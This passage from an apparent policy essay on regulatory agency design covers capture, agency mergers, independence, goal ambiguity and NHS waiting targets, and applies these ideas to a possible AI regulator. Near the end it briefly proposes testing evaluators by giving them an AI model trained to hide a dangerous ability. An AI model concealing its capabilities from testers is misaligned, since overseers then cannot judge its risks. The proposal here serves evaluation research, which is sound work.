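The US Consumer Product Safety Commission is a hard case for Macey's argument. It deals with a problem, dangerous consumer products, so it regulates makers of many different goods. Yet *Insulating Agencies*, an article on designing agencies to resist capture, describes the pressure in consumer protection as coming mostly from one side, and uses the commission's experience to show that capture is still a danger. Toy and heater makers are in different industries, but they are hardly rivals. Neither gains from stricter rules for the other, and both would like safety rules in general to cost less.

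Other broad laws seem to have resisted capture better. Bagley told the US Senate's judiciary committee that the health and safety statutes Congress passed from 1970, such as the Clean Water Act, applied across the economy and made it much harder to argue that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. This supports Macey only modestly, because the laws may have escaped industry control for reasons unrelated to rivalry between industries. Capture theorists also adapted their argument, pointing out that industry groups are much better organised than the public, an advantage that companies keep when they share a regulator.

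Extending an AI agency's mandate to more industries would have mixed results. Companies that build products on frontier models would probably side with the developers, since both want new models approved quickly and cheaply. Banks might press for strict tests of whether a model can break into computer systems, because they would lose money if it could. They would have less reason to spend money arguing about biological dangers, so the agency might hear a well-funded argument for caution only about hacking.

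### Merging the regulators of rival markets

Even when two industries compete, there is a case for leaving them under separate agencies. Albrecht and colleagues, all of whom had recently worked for the CFTC, model officials who want a busy market, little fraud and plenty of rules. Rules give officials power and protect them from blame, since an agency can answer a scandal by pointing to the rule that somebody broke. Up to a point, rules also help traders, because people trade less when they fear fraud. Beyond that point, another rule costs more than the fraud it prevents, but officials keep adding rules until the lost trade matters more to them than the next rule.

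A simplified version shows how a merger changes this choice. Let r be the amount of regulation beyond the efficient level. Each unit of r drives away one unit of trade, which officials value at 1. They value each further unit of regulation at 2 − r, so its value to them falls as r rises. Two separate regulators will each stop where 2 − r = 1, at r = 1.

Suppose the markets are substitutes, and half the trade that leaves one goes to the other. A merged agency keeps that half, so it loses only 1/2 unit of trade for each unit of regulation, and it regulates up to r = 1.5. If the markets are complements, which people use together, regulation in one also reduces trade in the other, say by half a unit. The merged agency counts both losses, a total of 3/2, and stops at r = 0.5. Merging the agencies therefore increases excessive regulation when the markets are substitutes and reduces it when they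 are complements.

Albrecht and colleagues believe that securities and futures are substitutes, and that they would probably be less likely to choose one regulator than any other number. Edward Fleischman, a former SEC commissioner, objected in a published comment that the markets are partly substitutes and partly complements, in proportions that keep changing. Albrecht and colleagues accepted that reality is more complicated, but held to their main point that officials' incentives affect which structure works best.

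Macey's reasoning starts from the same rivalry but supports separate agencies. If stock and futures exchanges compete, a single agency will hear from both, but traders will have nowhere else to go when it regulates too much. The choice depends partly on whether favouritism or excessive regulation is the greater danger.

It also depends on who bears the harm. The model treats regulation as efficient when it produces the most trade. That is reasonable if the traders are the victims of fraud, but the model is a poor guide to dangers that fall on other people. If an AI developer could move to a more lenient regulator, the developer and its customers might be pleased while everyone else faced a greater risk from an engineered pathogen.

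### Work that a broad agency may neglect

A broad agency also has more to do, and the career-concerns model gives one reason its staff may put less effort into each task. Carrigan and Poole describe what happened at the Social Security Administration, Wilson's example of an agency with a simple mission, after Congress told it to evaluate disability claims as well. Employees who had been paying benefits now had to be much more adversarial toward applicants, and the agency's culture suffered badly.

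Opponents of merging the SEC and the CFTC expect something similar. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, predicts in *An SEC-CFTC Merger Would Not Save Money* (2025) that the CFTC would become a neglected division of the SEC because its work has so little in common with that of the other divisions. The paper also quotes a 2007 speech by Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, who said that the two staffs could move into one building and still have "two different Congressional mandates". This is a fair warning about mergers that leave the old statutes in place, but Congress could rewrite them at the same time.

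Supporters of a merger reply that a single agency would be easier to hold responsible. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has argued that such an agency would probably fail less often because it would find it harder to avoid blame. This is close to Tirole's worry that nobody is accountable when several agencies share a task, but here it supports a broader agency. Companies would also have one set of rules to follow. The centre concedes that a merger would make it harder to experiment with different approaches. The CFTC had traditionally relied on general principles and the SEC on detailed rules.

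Carrigan and Poole add that an agency with several missions can share information among them and avoid duplicated work and turf wars. These gains shrink if its managers put the missions in separate divisions to restore focus. A broad agency therefore can't count on getting all the benefits of combining tasks while keeping the focus of a small one.

Advocates of broad and narrow mandates both cite central banks as a success. *Depoliticizing Financial Regulation* cites the Federal Reserve's control of monetary policy as proof that broad delegation to a single agency can resist special interests, whereas Tirole credits central banks' narrow missions. Both descriptions fit, because the Federal Reserve has few monetary goals but wide freedom in how to pursue them. Its success is therefore better evidence for discretion over means than for a long or vague set of goals. The article also treats a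 high degree of political independence as necessary for that success, and Congress can give an agency a broad mandate without making it independent.

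## The view that structure and procedure matter more than breadth

Most agencies, like the Federal Reserve, combine several features that could explain how well they perform. Some scholars think breadth often matters less than what other jobs an agency has, how its divisions work together, who controls its budget and what steps it must take before making a decision.

### Regulators with a second job

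The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Carrigan, who started with three disasters: the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear meltdown. After each, critics blamed a regulator's mix of duties. Japan's nuclear safety agency, for example, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Three famous failures could not show that regulators with mixed duties usually do badly, so Carrigan looked for a larger sample.

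He compared 144 US federal agencies by how well their programmes achieved their goals, as scored from 0 to 100 by White House budget officials between 2002 and 2008. He counted an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants or research. He also used a government survey that asked staff whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities.

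| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored nine points lower than the other 106 agencies taken together, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan allowed for each agency's budget and political leaning, and the same when he compared agencies only within their own department. He had to allow for political leaning because the officials, who worked for President George W. Bush, gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation.

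Carrigan's figures don't fit the claim, made by critics after the three disasters, that the regulators had neglected regulation for their other work. The 38 agencies did about as badly on regulatory programmes, with an average score of 49.0, as on the rest, with 48.2. Agencies that combined loans, research or competitive grants with other work did not score significantly lower, although those that combined direct public services with other work did.

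Wilson would have expected staff with two jobs to lose their sense of mission. The survey partly supports this, since agencies whose staff understood the goals better also scored higher. But when Carrigan allowed for this understanding, the gap shrank by only about 14%, from 9.5 points to 8.2. When he compared agencies within departments, it made no measurable difference. One survey question is a rough measure of how clear an agency's goals are, though two other versions gave similar results.

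Carrigan explains the rest of the gap with his distinction between goals and tasks. Governments often combine jobs with conflicting goals because the people doing them need each other's information. Managers can keep the two groups apart so that each can concentrate, but then the groups don't share that information, and putting them together brings their goals into conflict. Either way, the agency has a harder job than one with a single purpose.

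These results concern the number of jobs an agency has, not the scope or wording of its mandate. A regulator that covered every industry under a vague standard, and did nothing else, would count as single-purpose. The study therefore supports not giving an AI regulator the extra job of promoting the industry, but it doesn't show whether legislators should list the hazards in the regulator's mandate. Mixed duties, political leaning and budget together account for only about 11% of the variation in scores. Some of the remainder must be error in the ratings, but other influences, such as the quality of an agency's leaders, could explain much of it.

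### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which the US Interior Department set up in 1982 to replace a divided system. Until then, one bureau had leased areas of seabed to oil companies while another, the US Geological Survey, supervised the drilling and collected royalties, the government's share of the proceeds. The two bureaus duplicated some work and neglected other work, and the Geological Survey's scientists were bad at collecting royalties. An official commission found that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies took oil without reporting it. The new agency took over the leasing, the safety rules and the collection of revenue.

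In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, killed 11 workers and led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. People soon settled on the usual explanation, that an agency responsible for safety, revenue and leasing would go easy on safety, because strict rules slow drilling and so reduce revenue and the number of leases. On this view, the agency would also grow close to the companies.

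There was evidence that the agency was close to the companies it regulated. The department's inspector general found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted meals, tickets to sports events, and hunting and fishing trips from offshore operators. Some of the agency's scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when they warned of environmental risks. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency, which he said had "three distinct and conflicting missions."

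Carrigan doubts that collecting revenue had much to do with it. The agency's founders had deliberately kept that work separate, so most of the accountants were in Colorado, while most of the engineers and inspectors were in Louisiana. The offshore staff did not pass on corrected production figures that the auditors needed. If the agency had sacrificed safety to revenue, it should have been good at collecting revenue. Yet between 1986 and 2009, Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about the revenue division and only seven mainly about the offshore division.

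Critics also pointed out that Congress let the agency keep some of the rent companies paid on their leases. But this rent came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so approving more production would have reduced it, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. This answers the criticism well for ordinary inspectors, but less well for the few senior officials who dealt with both revenue and safety. Carrigan concedes that they may have felt the conflict.

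One division, however, handled both leasing and safety, and its staff worked closely together. Carrigan accepts that these goals could conflict, but argues that safety lost out because elected politicians wanted more oil. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, President George H. W. Bush banned drilling off much of the coast, and the agency scaled back its leasing. From the mid-1990s, politicians pushed for more drilling. A 1995 law suspended royalties on new leases in deep water, and a 2006 law ordered the agency to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf, most of them previously off limits, within a year.

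Congress also largely stopped asking about safety. The agency's officials testified at 21 hearings on offshore regulation between 1982 and 1993, but at only two between 1994 and 2009. Public opinion moved in the same direction. In Gallup's polls, Americans who put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who chose growth by almost four to one in 1991, but were in the minority by early 2010. An agency that put safety first would have had to defy Congress, the president and much of the public.

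The agency also had a practical reason to cooperate with the companies. Nobody yet knew how to drill safely at such depths, so the agency and the industry worked out standards together. Some of these remained voluntary for a long time. Talks about requiring safety management systems began in 1991, but the resulting practices became compulsory only after the disaster.

Offshore operations spilled almost 380,000 barrels between 1965 and 1970 but only about 10,000 between 1992 and 1997, so there was no warning in the safety record. Carrigan points out that a run of good years is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, and he does not claim to settle whether the agency neglected safety.

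The two accounts overlap. The oil industry also wanted more drilling, and if it persuaded Congress to want the same, it captured the agency indirectly, because the agency obeyed Congress. Carpenter and Moss's test would require evidence that the industry's efforts caused the change in Congress, which Carrigan does not try to provide. In his account, the agency's design is also partly to blame. A separate safety regulator would still have faced politicians who favoured drilling, but a different agency would have received the order to lease 8.3 million acres.

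### Splitting the agency and putting it back together

Salazar's reform created separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. The revenue office opened within months because it already operated on its own. Leasing and safety took until October 2011 to separate because their staffs relied on each other's work. Carrigan warned that the new arrangement closely resembled the one that had failed before 1982.

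The government has since reversed half of the reform. In July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* cites better coordination and less duplication, much as the founders of the old agency did. Newsday (2026) reported that the merger was also meant to speed up drilling permits.

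Opponents of recombining the offshore agencies have returned to the 2010 argument for separating them. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* cites an independent commission's finding that having one agency lease the seabed and police safety created dangerous conflicts of interest. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office, senior Democrats have asked Congress's auditors to examine whether the merger could weaken oversight.

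Carrigan's work gives some support to each side. Giving one body both goals probably does improve coordination. But it also makes it easier for politicians to get that body to favour the goal they prefer, and this administration has made clear that it prefers faster permits.

### Independence and its price

If the pressure on a regulator comes from politicians, legislators might do more good by making it independent than by narrowing its mandate. They usually do this by forbidding the dismissal of the agency's head without good cause, putting a bipartisan board with fixed terms in charge, or letting the agency raise its own money. In their review of the research, Carrigan and Poole find that every such design choice has a drawback.

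An independent agency gives companies some assurance that the rules won't change with each election, so they can invest with more confidence. Its staff have more reason to become experts, because politicians are less likely to overturn their decisions. More independent European competition authorities also investigate and punish more cases. But voters lose some control over an independent agency, and its decisions may be harder for outsiders to follow. When Carrigan and Poole wrote, US independent agencies, unlike other agencies, did not have to send their draft rules to the White House for review.

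Independence from politicians helps an agency resist capture when the industry has won over the politicians, but it removes a check on the agency if the industry has won over the agency itself. An agency may also be less independent than its statute suggests. In developing countries, how often the head of the central bank is replaced is a better guide to the bank's independence than its legal protections are.

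The same is true of decisions to combine or separate functions. Carrigan and Poole note that the distance between offices, the professional backgrounds of the staff and the links between computer systems can strengthen or undo what legislators intended. The Minerals Management Service was one agency in law, but its revenue and offshore divisions worked like separate agencies. Managers control many of these details, though they rarely choose their mandate.

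In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow looked for protections against capture beyond the standard legal ones. Carrigan and Poole describe some of these "equalizing insulators". One is funding that politicians do not control. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, so a bank that dislikes its rules gains less by lobbying the committees that set other agencies' budgets. Some people worry that regulators funded by industry fees will serve the companies that pay them, but Carrigan and Poole found little evidence on whether this happens.

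Another protection is to limit moves between the agency and the industry, so that officials have less reason to please a future employer. Barkow would also restrict moves between agencies, because officials from a more politicised agency may bring political ties with them.

Such limits can make it hard to find staff. Most of the inspectors in the Louisiana office had once worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and some had known the crews all their lives. Elizabeth Birnbaum, the agency's former director, told the commission on the disaster that schools did not teach the work and that "you have to spend some time under the hood". An AI regulator would have a similar problem because it would need to recruit from the developers. A waiting period before officials could join a developer might put off good recruits and would do nothing about the friendships they already had.

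Barkow's list also includes the capacity to do research. An agency with its own scientists does not have to take a company's word about a risk, and publishing its findings makes it more awkward for politicians to side with the company. This protection seems especially useful for AI, because developers know so much more than their overseers. It depends on managers letting scientists report what they find, and some scientists at the Minerals Management Service said their managers did not.

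### Steering an agency by its procedures

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast gave another reason not to dwell on how a mandate states its goals. In articles published in 1987 and 1989, which Carrigan summarises, they argued that legislators can steer an agency through the procedures it must follow. Punishing an agency after it has strayed often comes too late, because by then some group has gained from the new policy and will resist attempts by Congress to restore the old one. Legislators therefore do better to make it hard for the agency to stray.

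The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US agencies to announce a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it and show how the evidence supports the decision. Groups that would lose from the rule get an early warning and can complain to Congress, so legislators don't have to watch the agency themselves. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this to relying on fire alarms instead of police patrols.

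Procedures can also strengthen one group's position for years. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made agencies assess how their decisions would affect the environment, and environmental groups could sue if an agency did this badly. Congress did not have to say how much weight each agency should give to the environment. Congress could likewise leave "adequate protection" from AI undefined but require the regulator to publish its test results and hear from outside researchers before clearing a model.

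The studies that Carrigan reviews give this theory mixed support. Requiring agencies to analyse a rule's costs and benefits seems to restrain them more than requiring them to invite comments. Most researchers have not found that procedures tilt later decisions towards the groups that legislators meant to help. The political scientist Terry Moe objected that alarms which go off only when an agency does something outrageous leave it a great deal of freedom. The alarms also depend on who is paying attention. A developer has the resources to comment on every draft rule, while the people whom a dangerous model might harm may not know that the rule exists.

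The Minerals Management Service shows how an agency can follow a required procedure without taking it seriously. It had to study the environmental effects of drilling and employed scientists to do so, but one of them told a reporter that "you simply are not allowed to conclude that the drilling will have an impact".

### Choosing the structure and the mandate together

The main difficulty for this position is that legislators do not assign structures at random. They often decide on an agency's mandate, duties and independence in the same negotiation, with a particular problem in mind. If an agency does badly, the cause may be its structure, or it may be the hard problem that led legislators to choose that structure.

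A gap about as large as the one Carrigan found could appear even if combining functions had no effect. Suppose that agencies with easy jobs score 60 and those with hard jobs score 40. If three quarters of the combined agencies have hard jobs, but only a quarter of the others do, the combined agencies will average 45 and the others 55. Splitting up the combined agencies in this example would achieve nothing. The example is plausible on Carrigan's own explanation, because he thinks governments combine functions when the work needs a lot of coordination.

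Carrigan addresses one form of the problem, which is that governments sometimes break up combined agencies because they are failing. That would leave mostly the better combined agencies in his sample, so the true gap would be larger than the one he measured. This argument does not account for agencies whose work was difficult from the start.

Research on independence has the same problem. Countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation, but Carrigan and Poole cite a study finding that in richer countries low inflation often came before independence. Voters and banks that dislike inflation may cause both. Politicians who expect to lose the next election also have a reason to make an agency independent, because that makes it harder for their successors to control.

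Some legislators may even want the agency to fail. Moe argued that opponents of a new agency bargain for structures that will hamper it, and used the Consumer Product Safety Commission as an example. The same opponents can also press for a vague mandate or a short list of hazards. If the agency then performs badly, a researcher who looked only at its mandate or only at its structure would blame whichever one they had studied.

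Comparing the same work under different arrangements avoids part of the problem, and offshore oil has had four arrangements since the 1970s. But other things changed at the same time. The 2026 merger came with a push for faster permits, so if accidents become more common, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the push was responsible.

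## Do clearer goals make an agency's performance easier to judge?

Legislators have to establish that an agency did badly before they can work out why. A clear goal may not help them do this if it concerns something nobody can observe, although supporters of narrow mandates expect exact goals to make it easier.

### Work that outsiders can see

In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson sorted agencies into four types by whether observers can see the staff's daily work and whether they can see its effects.

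| | Observers can see the results | Observers cannot see the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers can see the work** | Production agency, such as a pensions office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Observers cannot see the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a police patrol force |

The Social Security Administration, whose payments are easy to check, is a production agency. In peacetime, generals can watch their soldiers train but can't know whether those soldiers would win a war. In wartime, generals can't see what many of their soldiers are doing, but they find out who won each battle. Patrol officers work mostly out of their supervisors' sight, and nobody can say how many crimes the officers prevented.

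A body that prevents rare disasters is usually a procedural agency. Legislators can count a nuclear regulator's inspections but not the accidents it prevents, which are what they care about. Suppose the yearly chance of a major accident is 2% under a good regulator and 4% under a bad one. A good regulator would get through ten years without a major accident about 82% of the time, and a bad one about 66%. If legislators initially thought the two equally likely, ten years without a major accident should make them only 55% confident that their regulator was good. They would need more than a century without one to be 90% confident.

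Clearer wording would not solve this problem. "No more than one major accident in fifty years" is more exact than "adequate protection", but no committee can wait long enough to check it. Overseers of a procedural agency therefore tend to ask whether its staff followed the rules, which is easier to see but may have little to do with safety.

Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, suggested a way round a similar problem for city police. He thought searching for good city-wide measures was hopeless. The police may not be responsible for a rise or fall in murders. The usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, measure what officers do and may be unrelated to the level of crime.

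Wilson wanted the police to pick a problem in one neighbourhood, such as a bar with frequent brawls, and measure it before and after they acted. They could count calls for help from that address, or hire a resident to count the drug dealers on the street at set hours. Performance on such a goal is easier to judge because the goal is small and close to what officers do. A safety regulator could likewise report whether a plant had repaired a particular fault, although a list of repairs would not show how many faults remained.

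### Measuring how vague an agency's goals are

Scholars asserted for decades that vague goals harm public agencies, but few measured vagueness. Surveys did not help much, because public managers do not report vaguer goals than managers in private companies do, as Pandey and Wright point out in *Connecting the Dots in Public Management*.

Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, developed four measures of goal ambiguity that did not rely on managers' opinions, and applied them to 115 agencies:

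- Mission comprehension ambiguity is how hard the mission statement is to understand. They scored it with a readability formula.
- Directive goal ambiguity is the freedom officials have in turning the mission into instructions. They estimated it by comparing the volume of an agency's rules with the volume of the statutes behind them.
- Evaluative goal ambiguity is the room for argument about whether the agency is succeeding. It is higher when more of the agency's performance indicators are subjective or count work done instead of results.
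- Priority goal ambiguity is uncertainty about which goals come first. It is higher when an agency has more goals and targets.

Directive ambiguity comes closest to what lawyers mean by a vague mandate. An agency that writes a thousand pages of rules under a ten-page statute has had to decide a great deal itself. The other measures depend largely on what the agency writes about its own plans, and an agency can publish exact targets even if its statute is one sentence long.

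Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, then compared these measures with a survey of federal employees from 2000. They used the answers to score each agency on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity scored lower on all four, after allowing for many other differences between agencies. Those with more priority ambiguity scored lower on managerial effectiveness.

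Chan Su Jung applied the idea to individual programmes, of which an agency may run dozens. Jung used data from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which also produced the White House budget officials' scores in Carrigan's study. Agency staff proposed answers to about 25 questions on each programme, mostly yes-or-no, and the budget officials decided which to accept. A programme's purpose and design made up 20% of its score, planning 10%, management 20% and results 50%. Officials rated a programme "effective" if it scored at least 85 out of 100 and "ineffective" if it scored below 50. If it lacked acceptable performance measures, they labelled it "results not demonstrated" whatever its score.

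Jung's 2009 dissertation, *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, examined 767 of these programmes. It measured how far their goals lacked specific targets, lacked dates, and left room for argument about progress. Programmes whose goals were more ambiguous in any of these ways tended to get lower ratings. In *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs*, Jung (2014) again found lower ratings for programmes with vaguer goals, after allowing for other influences on the scores.

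The dissertation also calculated how often 97 federal agencies achieved their programmes' goals. On all three measures of ambiguity, agencies with vaguer goals achieved them less often. Management capacity, the number of staff, the number of programmes and the agency's place in the government also helped predict its success.

### Other explanations for the pattern

These findings favour exact goals, but Chun and Rainey relied on employees to judge their own agencies. Employees with a numerical target may rate themselves as productive partly because they have a number to point to. The measures of goal ambiguity did not come from the same survey, which makes one common error less likely. A gloomy employee could lower an agency's performance score but could not make its goals look vaguer.

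Jung and Rainey (2011), in *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, also used separate sources, measuring goal ambiguity with the budget office's data and motivation with a 2005 staff survey. In agencies with vaguer goals, employees were less likely to say that their duty as public servants motivated them to do a good job. This supports Wilson's argument about mission, although motivated employees don't always perform well.

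A more serious flaw in the programme ratings is that they directly rewarded clear goals. Programmes scored higher on planning if they had specific long-term measures, ambitious targets and dates for reaching them. The results questions then covered progress towards those goals, so a programme without them had little progress to report.

Suppose two programmes do equally good work and both score 80 for design and for management. The one with clear goals scores 90 for planning and 60 for results. The one with vague goals scores 40 for planning and, because it can't prove its progress, only 30 for results. Their overall scores are 71 and 51. A researcher would find a 20-point advantage for the programme with clear goals, and controlling for programme size or type would not remove it.

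Jung's measure of goal achievement depends less on the budget officials' opinion of a programme's planning. But agencies helped choose their targets, and an agency can achieve more of its goals by choosing easier ones.

A hard job could also produce both vague goals and weak results, much as it could explain the low scores of Carrigan's multiple-purpose regulators. Chun and Rainey's first study supports this explanation, since goals tended to be vaguer in agencies that dealt with complex problems or faced competing demands. Preventing homelessness, for example, is harder both to define and to do than paying pensions. Exact targets from Congress would not make a homelessness agency's work any easier.

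Political attention may be part of the explanation too. Lee, in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, studied 115 federal agencies and found more evaluative and priority ambiguity in those that got more attention from Congress, the president and the media. Politicians who watch an agency closely may keep giving it new priorities, or they may pay more attention to agencies whose work is contentious. The link between congressional attention and unclear priorities was weaker in agencies that had a board, or whose leaders had fixed terms or required qualifications. None of these protections weakened the link between presidential attention and unclear priorities.

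Pandey and Wright found a similar pattern in their survey of managers in state human service agencies. Some kinds of political influence were associated with vaguer goals, and managers with vaguer goals were less sure what their own jobs required. Pandey and Wright suggest that some of what economists call shirking may be confusion among officials who get conflicting instructions. If so, a clear statute will help only as long as politicians don't keep adding to it.

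### When the measured task crowds out the rest

Exact goals may damage the work they leave out, even if they improve the work they describe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

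In a simple case, the employer can measure one of the worker's two tasks exactly and cannot measure the other at all. The best reward for a unit of measured work is B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ is the value of one more unit of the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work.

Suppose an extra inspection is worth 3, an extra hour of open-ended investigation is worth 5, and each inspection takes half an hour away from investigation. The best reward for an inspection is then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If each inspection took away 36 minutes, the best reward would be zero. But if inspecting a plant made it easier to investigate, the reward should be more than 3.

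Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job that is worthless unless someone does an unmeasured task. If the worker finds the measured and unmeasured tasks equally tiring, any bonus for the measured one will lead the worker to drop the other completely. The employer then does best to pay a fixed wage, even though the measured task is valuable. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks, which is more plausible for officials with a strong sense of mission.

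One remedy is to sort tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure. One person gets the measurable tasks and strong rewards, while another gets the remaining tasks and weaker rewards. This can conflict with the career-concerns model, which implies that tasks needing similar skills should be grouped together. For example, running standard tests on AI models is easier to measure than looking for dangers that the tests miss, but the same specialists might be best at both.

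Another remedy is to restrict what else the worker may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such limits should be strictest when the main task is hard to measure, because the employer can't use a bonus to keep the worker's attention on it. This is an argument for giving an agency that prevents rare disasters a short list of duties, but against setting numerical targets for them.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

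Few agencies pay large bonuses, but a published figure can have the same effect if managers' jobs depend on it. In 2000 the British government announced that it would gradually lower the limit on how long patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) could wait for non-emergency hospital treatment. The limit fell from 18 months in March 2001 to six months by December 2005. The government published each hospital's results, gave hospitals that did well more freedom, and could dismiss the managers of those that did badly.

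Scotland did not adopt this system, so Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared how waits changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. They estimated that the policy cut the average English wait by 13 days, from roughly 94. It took 55 days off the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded, while the shortest waits grew by about a day.

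They then checked whether work outside the targets had got worse. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays did not change relative to Scotland. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart-attack patients.

Hospitals did take more patients off their waiting lists. The target covered only patients on an active list, and a hospital could suspend someone who was not ready for treatment or remove them. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by about 2.5%. Propper and colleagues thought these increases probably either reflected better management of the lists or were too small to affect patients' health overall. But they measured the health of treated patients, and some of those removed may never have received hospital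 treatment.

Other research has been less reassuring. The Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes a 2018 study of 161 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run the hospitals. Trusts with shorter waits readmitted more patients, perhaps because they had sent some home too early, but their patients also reported larger improvements in health.

According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a history of NHS waiting policy, hospitals treated little more than before and met the targets by taking long-waiting patients ahead of more urgent ones. Propper and colleagues found an 11% rise in non-emergency admissions relative to Scotland, but this was partly because Scottish admissions fell, so the two accounts of activity conflict less than they seem to. However, Propper and colleagues found no sign that English hospitals under more pressure from the targets delayed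 urgent cases.

Ambulance services show that a clear target may achieve little on its own. From 1996, English services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, report that only one of 17 services with comparable records met the target in the year to March 2000. In the year to March 2005, after the government had made the target a key part of its published ratings, 14 did. The Welsh service had the same target without the ratings, and it continued to reach about 50% of these emergencies in time.

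*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a similar comparison of hospital waits in England and Wales, which also differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. England's targets again reduced waiting times. This fits Bovens's view that accountability requires consequences as well as information.

Consequences also give managers a reason to improve the figures without improving the service. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that an inspectorate found a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In 2004–05, hospitals officially dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time. One hospital in Bristol met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at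 least 25 patients lost their vision as a result.

When an organisation meets its target, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it improved, neglected other work, met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or falsified the data. Bevan and Hood recommended independent audits of the data and less predictable assessments, so that managers could not prepare for exactly what the assessors would measure.

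A missed target can also be hard to interpret. The NHS in England is currently expected to ensure that 92% of patients wait no more than 18 weeks. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, reports that it has missed this target for about a decade and that only around 65% of waits are now under 18 weeks. The shortfall is clear, but it doesn't prove that hospital managers are doing a bad job. The Health Foundation, a think tank, points to a rise in referrals from family doctors, which those managers do not control. Priorities can also be unclear even when a target is precise. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) blames the government's competing demands and concludes that the NHS is unlikely to achieve any of its goals.

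### Evidence that would settle the question

The hospital research is more convincing than the studies of American agencies because it follows similar organisations before and after a change. A comparable test of mandates would follow agencies that do the same work, where legislators make the goals of only some agencies more exact. US states might provide such a test, since many run similar inspection agencies and amend their statutes at different times. Researchers would need a performance measure that officials did not report themselves and that did not affect those officials' careers. They would also have to check the work that the new goals left out.

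Such a study would show whether exact goals improve performance. To test whether they make performance easier to judge, researchers could ask auditors to rank agencies whose quality was already known from another source. Some auditors would see each agency's results against exact goals, and others would see the same agencies' reports on vague goals. The researchers could then compare how accurate the two groups' rankings were.

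For agencies that guard against rare disasters, researchers could get the missing information on performance by planting faults for the agencies to find. They might give several testing bodies an AI model trained to hide a dangerous ability and record which bodies found it. If auditors could not use each body's record of meeting its stated goals to predict whether it would find the ability, those goals would be a poor guide to its performance, however clear they were.

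## Does a detailed mandate give legislators and courts more control?

Legislators who can tell that an agency has gone wrong still have to correct it. They can do this themselves, through hearings, budgets and new laws, or leave it to judges, who hear cases from people the agency has harmed. Supporters of narrow mandates expect detailed wording to help both legislators and judges. Recent court rulings give them some support, but research on legislators mostly explains why they write detailed laws and offers little evidence on whether agencies then obey them.

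### Inspections and complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways for legislators to oversee an agency. With "police patrols", legislators look for problems themselves, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups ways to watch the agency and complain, such as a right to see its documents or take it to court.

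McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators would usually rather wait for complaints than inspect an agency's work themselves, because inspectors spend much of their time on decisions that bother nobody. Handling a complaint takes a legislator little effort, and whoever made it will be grateful for the help. Congress may therefore have an agency under control even if it holds few hearings.

Complaints also help legislators when their own wording is vague. If Congress has told an agency only to provide "adequate protection", an inspector can't easily say whether a particular decision breaks that instruction. With a complaint, legislators can decide what they want the words to mean in a real case.

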